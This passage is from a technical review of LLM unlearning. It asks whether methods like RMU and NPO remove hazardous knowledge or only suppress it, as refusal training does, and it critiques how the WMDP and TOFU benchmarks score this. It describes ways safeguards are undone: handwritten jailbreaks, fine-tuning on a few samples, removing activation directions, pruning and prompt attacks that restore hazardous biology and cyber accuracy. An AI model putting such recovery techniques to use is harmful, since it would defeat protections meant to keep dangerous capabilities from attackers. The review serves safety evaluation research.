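RMU therefore belongs with IDK training if methods are classified by intention, although Li and colleagues presented it as a way to remove hazardous knowledge. The disagreement over gradient ascent and NPO is smaller than the table suggests, because Ren and colleagues also argue that gradient ascent suppresses knowledge, whatever its designers intended. They cite an experiment on TOFU that compared a model's internal representations of three groups of questions after unlearning. Questions about retained authors and about authors the model had never seen stayed close together, while those about forgotten authors moved far away. A model that had never read about the forgotten authors would have no reason to separate them from other unfamiliar ones. Ren and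 colleagues conclude that the model treats a forgotten author's name as a signal to produce a bad answer. Roger similarly calls current techniques "much closer to refusal training than to information removal" in his post.

The argument for the strict definition is that it makes the target precise. A forget set is a list of documents, and a model retrained without them provides an objective standard for having forgotten them. "Forget how to make a bomb" is a policy, and somebody has to decide whether it covers only step-by-step instructions or also much of ordinary chemistry. Yoon and colleagues accept such policies but object to papers that promise the effect of deleting data and report only that the model stopped answering. When retraining is too expensive, they recommend naming the best available substitute for the retrained model or making a weaker claim. They would also accept qualified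 terms such as "data unlearning" and "behaviour unlearning" if authors tied each to a particular guarantee.

Their proposal would settle the terminology but not what safety requires. If the aim is to prevent anyone from getting dangerous help from the model, making the knowledge inaccessible is enough by definition. Ren and colleagues think suppression may suffice for many commercial products, and even Yoon and colleagues call non-disclosure "often sufficient" when the goal is only to control outputs. Deeb and Roger concede that a model could in principle resist every jailbreak with the information still in its weights. But they argue that researchers tend to overestimate this resistance because nobody can try every jailbreak. For example, RMU withstood many automated attacks, but jailbreaks written by hand still broke it.

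Removing the information is more than safety strictly requires, but it also protects against jailbreaks that nobody has invented yet. Li and colleagues promised that unlearning would provide this protection, so the natural standard for judging unlearning is whether the information is absent from the model.

Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) argue in their survey, *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, that suppression can be enough for copyrighted text but that hazardous knowledge requires "true forgetting". They define this as equivalence to a model retrained without the forget set, and they find no method that achieves it. Their definition seems a poor fit for the threat, though, because the retrained model would protect against misuse only if the forget set contained every source from which it could learn the hazardous material.

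### Who has access to the weights?

The practical importance of the distinction depends on what an attacker can do to the model.

Users of a closed model can only send prompts. The provider can add filters, monitor accounts and close them, and refusal training is one of several safeguards. Whether the hazardous knowledge is suppressed or removed matters only once someone gets past all of these safeguards.

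Some providers also let customers fine-tune a closed model on their own examples. Li and colleagues list harmful fine-tuning as a threat that unlearning should address, and suggest that the provider could apply unlearning after the customer's training and before serving the model. The difference between suppression and removal is larger here, because a customer who doesn't have the knowledge may bring it back by training on something else if it is only suppressed, but would have to supply it if it had been removed. Ren and colleagues report that small amounts of related but harmless text have restored suppressed knowledge.

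With published weights, an attacker can fine-tune without oversight, alter activations and try again indefinitely. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which accompanied two open-weight models, says that determined attackers could fine-tune the models to bypass refusals, and that OpenAI could then neither add safeguards nor revoke access. Refusal training therefore offers little protection against such attackers. Removing the knowledge would offer more, but only against people who cannot find the missing material elsewhere. As Roger points out, a model can also use information that a user puts in the prompt, or work out some of the removed material from what it still knows.

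### What developers say they use

Public statements from 2025 and 2026 describe a small role for unlearning. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, on its member companies' practices, groups unlearning with data filtering as a way to limit what a model can do. It puts refusal training in a separate class, as a way to shape how a model behaves. The industry's scheme therefore assumes a difference in kind. But the report lists targeted unlearning as exploratory and warns that a modest amount of fine-tuning on a small dataset may reverse it. It also says that developers rely more on safeguards they apply after deployment. In the month that report came out, Ren and colleagues wrote that no commercial product claimed to have integrated unlearning.

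OpenAI filtered gpt-oss's pretraining data for harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, reusing filters from GPT-4o. It did not treat refusals as evidence that the weights were safe to publish. In an accompanying study, *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, OpenAI's researchers fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. The fine-tuned model performed worse than OpenAI o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" capability threshold in both fields. The study tests inaccessibility against a strong attacker. It does not measure what the weights hold, because the model was given a web browser in its biology training.

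Data filtering trivially meets retraining equivalence for the documents it catches, since the developer never trains on them. It gives a weaker guarantee that the weights lack the hazardous information. The Frontier Model Forum notes that models can acquire a dangerous capability by combining information from harmless sources, and that removing all dual-use science from the training data would make the models much less useful.

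A later statement by Anthropic is harder to classify. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026), Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026 and conceded that it was weaker than Mythos, a model it was withholding over safety concerns. In its announcement, Anthropic wrote that it had experimented during training with efforts to "differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities. That phrase could cover unlearning, data filtering or a change in what the company rewarded. Anthropic also released the model with separate cyber safeguards, so it was not relying on the reduction alone.

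## How do WMDP and TOFU score a model that refuses?

A benchmark that counted only the correct answers a model writes would score a model that refused every question as if it had forgotten everything. WMDP avoids this because its score doesn't depend on what the model writes. TOFU combines several measures, and a refusal reduces one of them almost to zero but may not change another at all. Either benchmark would easily distinguish a model that lacked the knowledge from one that had only learned to begin its replies with an apology. But real refusal training has side effects that make low scores much harder to interpret.

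### WMDP compares four letters

A WMDP question ends where the model should name an option. According to *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (Jang, Hossain and colleagues, 2025), standard test software then compares the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D" as the next token. It takes the most probable letter as the model's answer, even if the model would have written something else. Forced-choice accuracy is the share of questions on which that letter is right.

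Suppose the right answer to a question is B, and refusal training moves 99% of the probability to the word "Sorry". With invented numbers:

| Next token | Before refusal training | After refusal training |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.001 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.006 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.002 |
| D | 0.10 | 0.001 |
| Sorry | 0.00 | 0.990 |

A user would now get an apology 99 times out of 100. But training has divided all four answer probabilities by 100, which doesn't change their order. B is still three times as probable as C, so the question still counts as correct. If training did the same on every question, the WMDP score would not change, however reliably the model refused.

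The refusal-trained model of Łucki and colleagues still scored close to 25%, the level of guessing, so its training must also have changed the ranking of the options on a large share of the questions. In the example, C overtakes B once the ratio between them shifts by more than a factor of three, a small change compared with the hundredfold cut that learning to refuse has already made to both. A model computes the probabilities of all next tokens from the same final activations, so training that pushes those activations towards "Sorry" could easily disturb the small differences between the letters. A refusal loss doesn't reward the model for preserving the ranking of the letters, and the DPO loss also directly penalizes the right answer.

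Some studies score the written reply instead of the letter probabilities, and their results depend heavily on how they treat replies that are not a letter. In Jang and colleagues' results for Zephyr-7B after RMU, the model answered the biology questions with a bare letter only 37% of the time. If every other reply counts as wrong, its accuracy is 14.3%, well below the 25% expected from guessing. If every other reply gets 25% credit, its accuracy is 30.1%. Forced choice gives 30.2%. A model that refuses every question would score 0% under the first rule and 25% under the second. Its forced-choice score would depend on how it ranks the letters, so a WMDP score means little without knowing which rule produced it.

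### How much does refusing alone change the ranking?

One way to answer this is to score a model that refuses but whose weights are unchanged, so it certainly still has all its knowledge. Chen, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning*, while evaluating a new unlearning method for models that process images as well as text. They used MLLMU-Bench, which resembles TOFU and contains 500 invented people, each with a photograph, a biography and a set of questions. They fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B, an open 8-billion-parameter model, on these profiles and then tried to make it forget 5% of them.

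Two comparison methods made the original model refuse without training. One added an instruction to each question to reply only "I don't know". The other, activation steering, added a fixed vector to the model's activations while it ran. This vector was the average difference between the model's activations under an instruction to answer and under an instruction to refuse.

They put the same 120 four-option questions to each model twice. In one round the model could refuse, and in the other they took the most probable letter:

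| Qwen3-VL-8B | Correct when it could refuse | Refusals | Forced-choice accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| original | 61.7% | 0% | 64.2% |
| with an instruction to refuse | 0% | 100% | 43.3% |
| with activation steering | 0% | 92.5% | 45.8% |
| after Chen and colleagues' unlearning method | 5.0% | 70.0% | 15.8% |

Forced choice recovered a lot of the knowledge that the refusals had hidden. The model with the instruction went from no right answers to 52, and the steered model from none to 55, when guessing would give about 30. The original model got 77, so about half of its advantage over guessing had disappeared, although no weights had changed. Forced choice therefore underestimates what a refusing model knows, and some of the fall in a refusal-trained model's WMDP score could come from the refusing itself.

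Unlike refusal training, neither of these controls changes the weights. The study's closest equivalent to refusal training is its unlearning method without the loss that makes the right answer less probable. This version trains the model only to decline questions about the forgotten people and to keep answering questions about the others. The resulting model scored 50.0% in forced choice, so it kept nearly two thirds of the original model's advantage over guessing. Its refusals did not fully carry over to multiple choice, since it still chose the right option on 42.5% of the questions when it was free to refuse.

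That effect is much milder than the one Łucki and colleagues found with refusal training on WMDP. The two experiments differ in too many ways to say why. They used different types of model and different training losses, and Qwen3-VL-8B had only recently learned about these people through fine-tuning. Still, the comparison suggests that teaching a model to refuse doesn't always reduce its accuracy to chance. The drop may depend on how the model is trained, and a loss that lowers the right answer's probability is an obvious possible cause.

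The unlearning method itself produced a score of 15.8%, which is below chance and could mean that the model has learned to avoid the right answer. WMDP's usual score cannot distinguish this from ordinary guessing unless the effect is large. Chen and colleagues therefore checked where each model ranked the right answer among the four options. The original model ranked it first 77 times, second 31 times, third 11 times and last once. After unlearning, the counts were 19, 36, 36 and 29. Always choosing the unlearned model's second-ranked option would give the right answer 30% of the time, which is too close to the 25% expected by chance to be meaningful with 120 questions.

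From this they conclude that the model's preference for the right answer is really dispersed, at least under their tests. Another of their results makes this doubtful, because the unlearned model still answered 40.0% correctly on a separate test set with reworded questions and altered photographs of the forgotten people, compared with 60.8% for the original. Rewording the questions alone had recovered nothing, so the altered photographs probably made the difference. The model seems to have stopped connecting particular images with the facts but kept some of the facts in its weights.

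### Is a low score only a matter of format?

An unlearned model could write gibberish while still ranking the correct answer's letter above the others, so its replies would hide its knowledge much as a refusal does. To check for this, Jang and colleagues compared the accuracy of written replies with forced-choice accuracy on the WMDP biology questions. They tested models made with eight unlearning methods, including RMU, GradDiff and ELM (Erasure of Language Memory).

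Splitting the questions by the form of the reply makes the comparison clearest for RMU. The original Zephyr-7B answered 66.5% of the biology questions correctly.

| Reply of Zephyr-7B after RMU | Share of questions | Forced-choice accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| a bare letter | 37% | 38.9% |
| anything else | 63% | 25.2% |

On most questions, the model gave no proper answer, and forced choice scored 25.2%, no better than guessing. It would have scored far higher if the model had still ranked the options correctly while replying in gibberish, so RMU left nothing useful in either the replies or the letter probabilities. On the other questions, the model still replied in the right form and did clearly better than guessing, which raised the overall score to 30.2%.

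Jang and colleagues think the higher accuracy of the properly formatted answers lends some support to Jai Doshi and Asa Cooper Stickland's earlier hypothesis that unlearning mainly suppresses knowledge at the output. A simpler explanation is that RMU scrambles the activations on some questions but not on others, where the model can still both follow the format and use its knowledge. Or the questions it still answers may be easier or further from the forget set. Either way, the difference in accuracy fits better with Jang and colleagues' more general conclusion that the answer format is unlikely to be masking knowledge in these models.

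Unfortunately, the eight methods did not include refusal training or IDK training, even though a model trained to refuse would probably show the largest gap between written replies and letter probabilities.

The results for ELM show that ruling out a format problem is not enough to establish that a model has lost the knowledge. After ELM, Zephyr-7B usually replied with a letter and still scored only about 30%, so format cannot explain its low score. But when Jang and colleagues put irrelevant text in front of the questions, its accuracy rose to 57.3%, recovering about three quarters of what it had lost. The added text contained no biology, so the model could not have learned the answers from it. The same change had almost no effect on the RMU model.

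They also used linear probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict the right option from a model's activations. A successful probe shows that the activations carry information about the answer, whether or not the model uses it. With the irrelevant text added, the probes also did much better on the ELM model, but they found nothing useful on the RMU model. So the answer letters, the written reply and the activations can all show knowledge under one wording of a question but not under another, and a low score on one prompt doesn't show what the weights could produce for a different one.

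Low scores on WMDP can also come from general damage to the model. Four of the eight methods, including GradDiff, lowered accuracy on a 100-question version of MMLU too, so some of their drop on WMDP may not be specific to biology.

### How TOFU scores a written answer

The questions in TOFU's forget set are open-ended, so the model answers in a sentence. Maini and colleagues anticipated that refusals would be a problem, because if a model always abstains when asked about an author, its replies don't show whether the information is gone. They therefore score the text of the reply separately from the model's output probabilities.

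For the text they use ROUGE-L recall. It takes the longest series of words that appear in the same order in both the reply and the true answer, and divides its length by the number of words in the true answer. One TOFU answer has ten words: "Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in the genre of Historical Fiction." Some possible replies would score as follows:

| Reply | ROUGE-L recall |
|---|---|
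| Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in the genre of Historical Fiction | 1.0 |
| Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in the genre of Romance | 0.8 |
| Historical Fiction | 0.2 |
| I do not know the answer | 0.1 |

A wrong answer in the expected wording scores four times as high as a correct but short one. The refusal scores lowest, and its 0.1 comes only from the word "the". Because recall ignores extra text, a model can also answer correctly, continue with meaningless repetition and still get a perfect score. Yuan and colleagues found a GradDiff model that scored 1 on ROUGE for an answer that placed the Eiffel Tower in Paris and then repeated the word "work".

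A model that doesn't know the answers to the forget set still gets a ROUGE score above zero. Llama-2-7B scored 0.36 on the TOFU questions before it had learned anything about the authors they ask about, according to Maini and colleagues, and Yuan and colleagues measured 0.41 for a reference model on the forget set. Many papers treat a lower score as better forgetting, but a score near zero is evidence that the model is refusing or producing gibberish rather than that it doesn't know the answers.

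### The truth ratio

The truth ratio compares the probability the model assigns to the right answer with the probabilities it assigns to similar wrong ones, regardless of what the model would write. GPT-4 wrote a paraphrase of each true answer and five false versions with the same sentence structure. For the question above, the paraphrase is "Carmen Montenegro's primary literary genre is Historical Fiction", and a false version ends in "Romance" instead. Maini and colleagues use a paraphrase because fine-tuning may have made the exact original wording unusually probable.

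For an answer of n tokens with probability P, let m = P^(1/n). This is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, and it stops long answers from scoring low merely because they are long. Then

truth ratio = (average of m over the five wrong answers) / (m for the paraphrased right answer)

A ratio well below 1 means the model favours the right answer, a ratio near 1 means it has no preference, and a ratio above 1 means it favours the wrong answers.

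Suppose a model gives each token of the right answer a probability of 0.6 and each token of the wrong answers 0.1, and every answer has ten tokens. The truth ratio is 0.1/0.6, or about 0.17. Refusal training now teaches the model to begin its replies with "I". This cuts the probability of the first token of every other answer a hundredfold and changes nothing else. The tenth root of 100 is about 1.58, so m falls by a factor of 1.58 for right and wrong answers alike:

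| Measure | Before refusal training | After refusal training |
|---|---|---|
| m for the right answer | 0.60 | 0.38 |
| m for the wrong answers | 0.10 | 0.063 |
| Truth ratio | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| ROUGE | close to 1 | close to 0 |

The truth ratio has not changed, although the model now refuses almost every time. The example is fairly close to real TOFU questions, because the right and wrong answers usually open with the same words, so making those words less probable lowers the probability of both answers. If the answers differ in length, the effects cancel only approximately. With nine tokens in the wrong answers instead of ten, the ratio would fall slightly, to 0.16.

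TOFU's truth ratio and WMDP's ranking of answer letters both compare right answers with wrong ones and leave out the probability the model assigns to refusing. They also share a weakness, since refusal training can disturb the comparison between right and wrong answers.

### From truth ratios to forget quality

A single truth ratio doesn't show whether a model has forgotten an author, because some answers are easy to guess. If an author has a Japanese name, even a model that has never read about her will favour a birthplace in Japan. Maini and colleagues therefore compare the whole set of ratios with those of the reference model, using a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test:

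1. Compute the truth ratio of every forget-set question in the unlearned model, and again in the reference model.
2. For each model, plot the share of questions whose ratio is at or below x, for every value of x. This gives two rising curves.
3. Measure D, the largest vertical gap between the curves.
4. Compute the p-value, which is the probability of a gap at least that large if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution.

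TOFU calls this p-value forget quality, and higher is better. A p-value below the usual threshold of 0.05 means the test can distinguish the unlearned model from one that was never trained on the forget set. Before any unlearning, a Llama-2-7B model trained on all 200 authors had a p-value of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ on the 10% forget set.

A model that refused every question but kept its old truth ratios would get that same tiny p-value. So a model that only outputs "I don't know" could have forget quality, as TOFU defines it, as bad as that of a model with no unlearning. Zhang and colleagues write that such a model has good forget quality "in certain sense", which is true of its replies.

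Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning*, give another reason to compare with a reference model instead of rewarding low probabilities. They retrained Llama-2-7B without TOFU's forget set and found that the probabilities of the forgotten answers still varied widely, depending on how well the remaining data explained them, so there is no single low value that an unlearned model should reach. They also used the original model to compute the log likelihood of two replies to a forget-set question. A sensible wrong answer from the retrained model scored −1.00 and a collapsed model's repetition of the word "keen" scored −1.50, so a rule that favours the lowest likelihood would rank the repetition above the sensible answer.

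Forget quality is a p-value, so it depends on the number of questions as well as the size of the difference. For two sets of n ratios each, it is roughly 2e^(−nD²), where D measures the difference. If D is 0.3, the p-value is about 0.055 for the 40 questions of the 1% forget set, which is a pass, but about 3 × 10⁻⁸ for the 200 questions of the 5% forget set. Forget quality is therefore only comparable between models that had to forget the same amount. A pass may also only mean that there were too few questions to detect a difference between the models. And because the test compares distributions, two models could pass even if they favoured the right answer on entirely different questions.

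TOFU plots forget quality against model utility, which combines nine numbers: the probability of the right answer, ROUGE and a version of the truth ratio, each measured on the retained authors, real authors and general facts. Maini and colleagues take the harmonic mean, so if eight numbers are 0.8 and the ninth is 0.01, the utility is only 0.08. If a model refused every question about the retained authors, the low ROUGE score alone would bring its utility close to zero, even if it still knew everything about them.

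### How IDK training did

In *TOFU*, IDK training did not produce convincing forgetting, and neither did the other three methods: gradient ascent, GradDiff and a variant that keeps the model's predictions on the retain set close to the original's. On the 1% forget set with Llama-2-7B, utility looked stable, but no method's forget quality exceeded 0.01. Even with twice the training, ten passes over the data, none exceeded 0.05. On the larger forget sets, some models reached high forget quality, but by then they were unusable.

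Low forget quality shows that a model differs from one that was never trained on the data, but not whether the difference is due to refusal, incomplete forgetting or damage. On the 1% set, IDK training gave the result one would expect from a model that had only learned to refuse, but gradient ascent, which doesn't teach refusal, gave a similar result.

When IDK training and GradDiff had more authors to forget, utility dropped sharply while forget quality improved, then recovered while forget quality got worse again. Maini and colleagues attribute this to the forget and retain terms of the loss pulling against each other. Because both scores change so much during training, a paper's result for IDK training can depend a good deal on when the experimenter stopped.

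Zhang and colleagues reported that NPO with a retain term balanced forget quality and utility better than existing methods. They were the first to get reasonable results when a model had to forget half of the TOFU authors, whereas earlier methods already struggled with 10%. Forget quality is based on the truth ratio, so a model can't score high just by changing the first word of its replies. The results are therefore some evidence that NPO changes the relative probabilities the model assigns to right and wrong answers, which refusal training in the ideal case does not, but they don't establish that the information has left the weights.

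Yuan and colleagues made the most detailed comparison, on the version of Llama-2-7B tuned for chat, but with a different measure. They object to using a reference model as the standard because nobody can predict how an ideally retrained model would behave. Their alternative, forget efficacy, is one minus the average of five scores on the forget set:

- ROUGE
- the average probability of the true answer's tokens
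- a truth-ratio score, which is high when the model clearly distinguishes right from wrong answers
- the similarity in meaning between the model's replies before and after unlearning
- the share of replies from which the true answer follows

Each cell in the table gives utility first and forget efficacy second. Higher forget efficacy is supposed to mean better forgetting. All methods except IDK+AP use the ordinary retain term.

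| Method | Forget 1% | Forget 5% | Forget 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDK training | 0.67 / 0.77 | 0.00 / 0.80 | 0.06 / 0.76 |
| IDK+AP | 0.76 / 0.76 | 0.75 / 0.75 | 0.75 / 0.74 |
| DPO with a refusal | 0.76 / 0.53 | 0.00 / 0.82 | 0.00 / 0.80 |
| NPO | 0.64 / 0.61 | 0.55 / 0.69 | 0.56 / 0.77 |
| GradDiff | 0.67 / 0.59 | 0.00 / 0.88 | 0.56 / 0.93 |

These figures date from 2024 and come from a model that was already a year old, so they don't show how well IDK training would work on a current model. They are still useful for seeing how refusals are scored.

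Plain IDK training lost almost all its utility once the model had to forget ten or more authors, because the model began refusing other questions too. IDK+AP largely fixed this, with higher utility than NPO on all three forget sets and higher forget efficacy on two. Going by this table, a developer would choose IDK+AP, which teaches the model to say "I don't know", over NPO, which was designed for unlearning.

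But a model that has forgotten nothing can score high on forget efficacy by refusing. Take the invented model from the truth-ratio example, which still gives every token of the right answer after the first a probability of 0.6. Its average token probability is 0.54, and its truth-ratio score is 1 − 0.17, or 0.83. The other three scores depend on the reply, so they are close to zero for a refusal. The five scores average 0.27, which gives a forget efficacy of 0.73. That is higher than NPO's scores on the 1% and 5% forget sets, and IDK training's real scores, between 0.76 and 0.80, are only slightly higher.

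A reference model, by contrast, would lose points for every word in its guesses that happened to match the correct answer. The method with the highest forget efficacy in the study, between 0.92 and 0.95, trains the model to assign equal probability to every token in its vocabulary on forget-set text. A model that had never been trained on text about these authors would not do that.

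## How do RMU and NPO compare with refusal training on hazardous knowledge?

A model trained to refuse can score as low on WMDP as an unlearned one, so Łucki and colleagues tried to recover the lost accuracy from their RMU, NPO and refusal-trained versions of Zephyr-7B, using the same kinds of test on each. They published the study in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025, after a first version in 2024. Nobody seems to have repeated the whole comparison since, so much of the debate about whether unlearning differs from refusal depends on these three models.

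### The three models

Łucki and colleagues used the RMU model that Li and colleagues had released, which was trained on WMDP's documents and Wikipedia text. They trained the NPO and refusal models themselves, with separate versions for biology and cybersecurity. For the training data, they had a small version of GPT-4o write about 10,000 four-option questions from each of WMDP's collections of documents.

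DPO trained the model to prefer one of 80 stock refusals, such as "I'm sorry, I can't help with that", over the correct option on hazardous questions, and to prefer the correct option over a refusal on harmless questions from the retain set. Half of the training examples were hazardous questions, a quarter were harmless ones, and a quarter came from OpenAssistant, a public collection of ordinary conversations. NPO trained the model to avoid the correct options on the same hazardous questions and used the harmless material for its retain term. In pilot runs without a retain term, the NPO models quickly collapsed.

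The questions had the same layout as WMDP's, and each rejected answer began with the letter of the correct option. DPO therefore penalised the token that forced-choice accuracy depends on. This probably explains much of why refusal training lowered forced-choice accuracy so much more here than in Chen and colleagues' experiment.

An early version of the refusal-trained model was trained only on questions in a chat template, the set of markers that separates the user's turn from the model's. It scored 28.7% on WMDP biology with the template and 46.8% without it. The weights were the same both times, so the model had kept knowledge worth at least 18 percentage points that the usual chat-format test would have missed. Łucki and colleagues then applied the template to a random half of the training examples, which lowered the final model's score in both formats.

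### What the recovery tests returned

None of the tests supplied the answers to the WMDP questions. They differed in how they intervened:

- **Fine-tuning on very little data.** Łucki and colleagues trained each model on between 5 and 1,000 examples from the forget set, the retain set or Wikipedia. The retain set for biology covers general biology and leaves out the hazardous material.
- **Removing activation directions.** They measured how a protected model's activations on hazardous questions differed on average from the original model's, and cancelled that difference at every layer while the model ran. The weights stayed the same.
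- **Pruning.** They deleted the weights that seemed to matter for hazardous text but not for MMLU. This came to 0.9% of the weights for RMU, 2.0% for NPO and 2.4% for DPO.
- **Logit lens.** They applied the model's last step, which turns activations into token probabilities, to the activations of earlier layers. The result is the letter the model would choose if it stopped at that layer.

The models started from slightly different scores, so it helps to express each result as a recovered share, the fraction of the lost accuracy that a test brings back:

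recovered share = (accuracy after the test − accuracy after protection) / (original accuracy − accuracy after protection)

RMU lowered biology accuracy from 64.4% to 29.9%. Fine-tuning on five forget-set samples raised it to 62.4%, recovering 32.5 of the 34.5 lost points, or 94%. If a model knows the answers to some questions and guesses the rest, 94% is also the share of forgotten answers that came back, because guessing shrinks the loss and the gain by the same factor.

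Łucki and colleagues report only accuracies. The shares in brackets follow from them by the formula.

| WMDP biology accuracy after | RMU | NPO | Refusal training (DPO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| no recovery test | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| fine-tuning on 5 forget-set samples | 62.4% (94%) | 47.4% (51%) | 57.3% (81%) |
| fine-tuning on 10 retain-set samples | 61.6% (92%) | 52.7% (66%) | 57.0% (80%) |
| removing activation directions | 64.7% (101%) | 45.1% (45%) | 50.7% (62%) |
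| pruning | 54.0% (70%) | 40.4% (31%) | 50.4% (62%) |
| logit lens, best layer | 31.8% (6%) | 38.6% (26%) | 48.2% (56%) |

Attacks through the prompt alone also worked on all three models, raising their accuracy to between 46% and 54%.

The fine-tuning results are hard to explain if RMU removed the knowledge. A gain of 32.5 points on 1,273 questions means about 414 more correct answers after fine-tuning on five short texts, which could not have contained nearly that many. Fine-tuning on ten samples of general biology produced almost as large a gain, while MMLU accuracy fell by less than two points. The same reasoning applies to the refusal-trained model, though nobody would have expected refusal training to remove the knowledge.

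RMU was easier to undo than refusal training in every test except the logit lens. Removing activation directions restored all of its lost accuracy, because RMU pushes hazardous text towards one fixed vector, which creates a single, consistent shift that can be cancelled. This full recovery required comparison with the original model. When Łucki and colleagues estimated the directions from the protected models alone, the highest accuracies were 54.6% for RMU, 49.4% for NPO and 56.1% for DPO, so RMU was no longer the easiest to undo.

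### Why RMU does well on the logit lens

The logit lens is the only test in the table that recovers less hazardous knowledge from both the RMU and NPO models than from the refusal-trained model. In the original Zephyr-7B, it recovers correct answers from about layer 19 of 32. In the refusal-trained model, it still recovers many of them at intermediate layers, which suggests that the model computes the answer and then replaces it near the final layer. In the RMU model, its accuracy stays close to guessing at every layer.

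The logit lens finds no answer in the later layers of the RMU model because RMU disturbs the activations at layer 7, before the model would normally have computed the answer. Cancelling this disturbance brought accuracy back to 64.7% without changing any weights, so RMU had not removed the knowledge. The logit lens therefore measures how early in the network a method blocks the answer, and RMU blocks it earlier than refusal training does.

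The size of the difference is uncertain because Łucki and colleagues give two figures for the refusal-trained model, 48.2% at the best layer in their table and 56% in the text. The higher figure would raise the recovered share from 56% to 77%. Their figures for this model after removing activation directions also differ, with 50.7% in the main table and 56.1% in an appendix. The RMU and NPO figures for that test differ by less than a point between the two tables, so some DPO results may come from an earlier version of the model. Neither mismatch changes the order of the three methods on either test.

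### Is unlearning no different from safety training?

In four of the five recovery tests, RMU is easier to undo than refusal training with DPO, and NPO is harder. The tests therefore don't separate the unlearning methods from refusal training. If the two approaches differed in kind, RMU and NPO should have resembled each other more than either resembled DPO.

Łucki and colleagues conclude that "existing unlearning methods are not different from safety training". They later write that NPO "shows signs of deep unlearning" because it was consistently more robust than DPO or RMU. These statements seem to conflict, since a method that unlearns more deeply than safety training would be different from it.

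They are easier to reconcile under the standard set by Łucki and colleagues, who count unlearning as a failure if even one method recovers significant accuracy without changing the weights, or by training on data that has little or nothing to do with the hazardous topic. All three methods fail. NPO's accuracy rose from 29.5% to 45.1% with its weights unchanged, and to 52.7% after training on ten samples of general biology. The same kinds of intervention undo all three methods, but the amount of accuracy recovered differs, and the ten-point gap between NPO and DPO after five samples is too large to ignore.

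NPO's resistance may not mean that it removed some of the knowledge. NPO may instead have suppressed the answers more thoroughly, because a model can lower the DPO loss by learning to refuse but can lower the NPO loss only by making the true answer less probable. General damage to the model is a less plausible explanation, since the refusal-trained model had lower MMLU accuracy and still recovered more.

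The strongest evidence that the models kept their hazardous knowledge is that fine-tuning on 1,000 retain-set samples fully restored the hazardous capabilities of all three, including the NPO model. The retain set's general biology might help with a few WMDP questions, but it is unlikely to teach a model all the specialised answers it had lost. The NPO model also recovered more from ten retain-set samples than from five forget-set samples. The sample counts differ, but if the hazardous facts were missing, the forget-set samples should have been clearly more effective because they contain such facts.

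A second NPO model also regained most of its lost biology accuracy after fine-tuning. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026), which proposes a way to make unlearning harder to reverse, applied NPO to Zephyr-7B and then fine-tuned the model on the forget set. Biology accuracy rose from 26% to 51% after three passes over the relearning data. In a separate test that varied the number of samples, it reached 63% with 60 samples, close to the 64.4% that Łucki and colleagues measured for the untouched model. NPO's advantage over refusal training at five samples may therefore be mostly that NPO models recover more slowly. The study didn't test a refusal-trained model, so it doesn't show whether one would have recovered faster.

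The claim about deep unlearning holds only if some of the lost accuracy never returns, however much unrelated training the model receives. The fine-tuning results show no sign of such a permanent loss. Łucki and colleagues' broader conclusion still holds in the limited sense that none of the three methods reliably removed the knowledge from the weights.

### How fair was the comparison?

Before any recovery test, NPO had lowered the model's MMLU accuracy by 6 points and refusal training (DPO) by more than 8, but RMU by only 1. Part of the WMDP accuracy that NPO and DPO lost may therefore reflect a loss of general ability, which a recovery test aimed at hazardous knowledge might not restore. Some tests also reduced general ability further. Removing activation directions lowered the NPO model's MMLU accuracy by another 6.5 points, to 45.6%, and the refusal-trained model's by 3 points, but left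 RMU's unchanged. NPO's recovered share of 45% on that test therefore probably underestimates the hazardous knowledge its weights still hold.

Training the DPO model to refuse questions on one subject also lowered its scores on others. The version trained to refuse only biology questions scored 33.5% on WMDP's cybersecurity questions, about the same as the version trained on cybersecurity (33.7%). The biology version also scored only 28.6% in chemistry, compared with 41.6% for the cybersecurity version. The baseline had thus become worse at technical multiple-choice questions in general, and some of what the tests recovered from it may be the ability to answer such questions at all.

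The RMU model was trained on documents, while the NPO and DPO models were trained on questions. Łucki and colleagues kept this difference when they tried to reverse the training, so five samples for RMU are not the same amount or kind of training as five samples for NPO or DPO. The comparison between NPO and DPO is cleaner because both used the same questions.

NPO and DPO differed in training strength as well as in loss. NPO's learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, was ten times as high as DPO's, and its training made three passes over the data instead of two. Łucki and colleagues chose these settings through a limited search for the best model of each type. But heavier training could make any method harder to reverse, so it is unclear how much of NPO's resistance comes from its loss.

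With 1,273 questions, random variation in which questions the benchmark includes gives each accuracy a standard error of about 1.4 points, or about 4 points of recovered share. This is too small to explain the differences between NPO and DPO. But there is only one model per method, so the standard error doesn't include variation between training runs with the same method.

The order of RMU and refusal training is less certain than the rest of the ranking. With the chat template, fine-tuning on five forget-set samples recovered 90% of the lost accuracy for RMU and 92% for DPO, so refusal training was no harder to undo than RMU. The same fine-tuning recovered only 49% for NPO, so NPO's advantage didn't depend on whether the chat template was used.

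The cybersecurity results make NPO's advantage look less general. Zephyr-7B initially scored only 42.6% on these questions, and NPO and DPO lowered that by less than ten points, so a one-point change in accuracy shifts the recovered share by about ten percentage points. Łucki and colleagues therefore base their main conclusions on biology.

| WMDP cybersecurity accuracy after | RMU | NPO | Refusal training (DPO) |
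|---|---|---|---|
| no recovery test | 27.7% | 32.7% | 33.5% |
| fine-tuning on 5 forget-set samples | 41.7% (94%) | 40.0% (74%) | 40.0% (71%) |
| removing activation directions | 41.6% (93%) | 35.0% (23%) | 36.9% (37%) |
| pruning | 41.8% (95%) | 33.1% (4%) | 33.6% (1%) |
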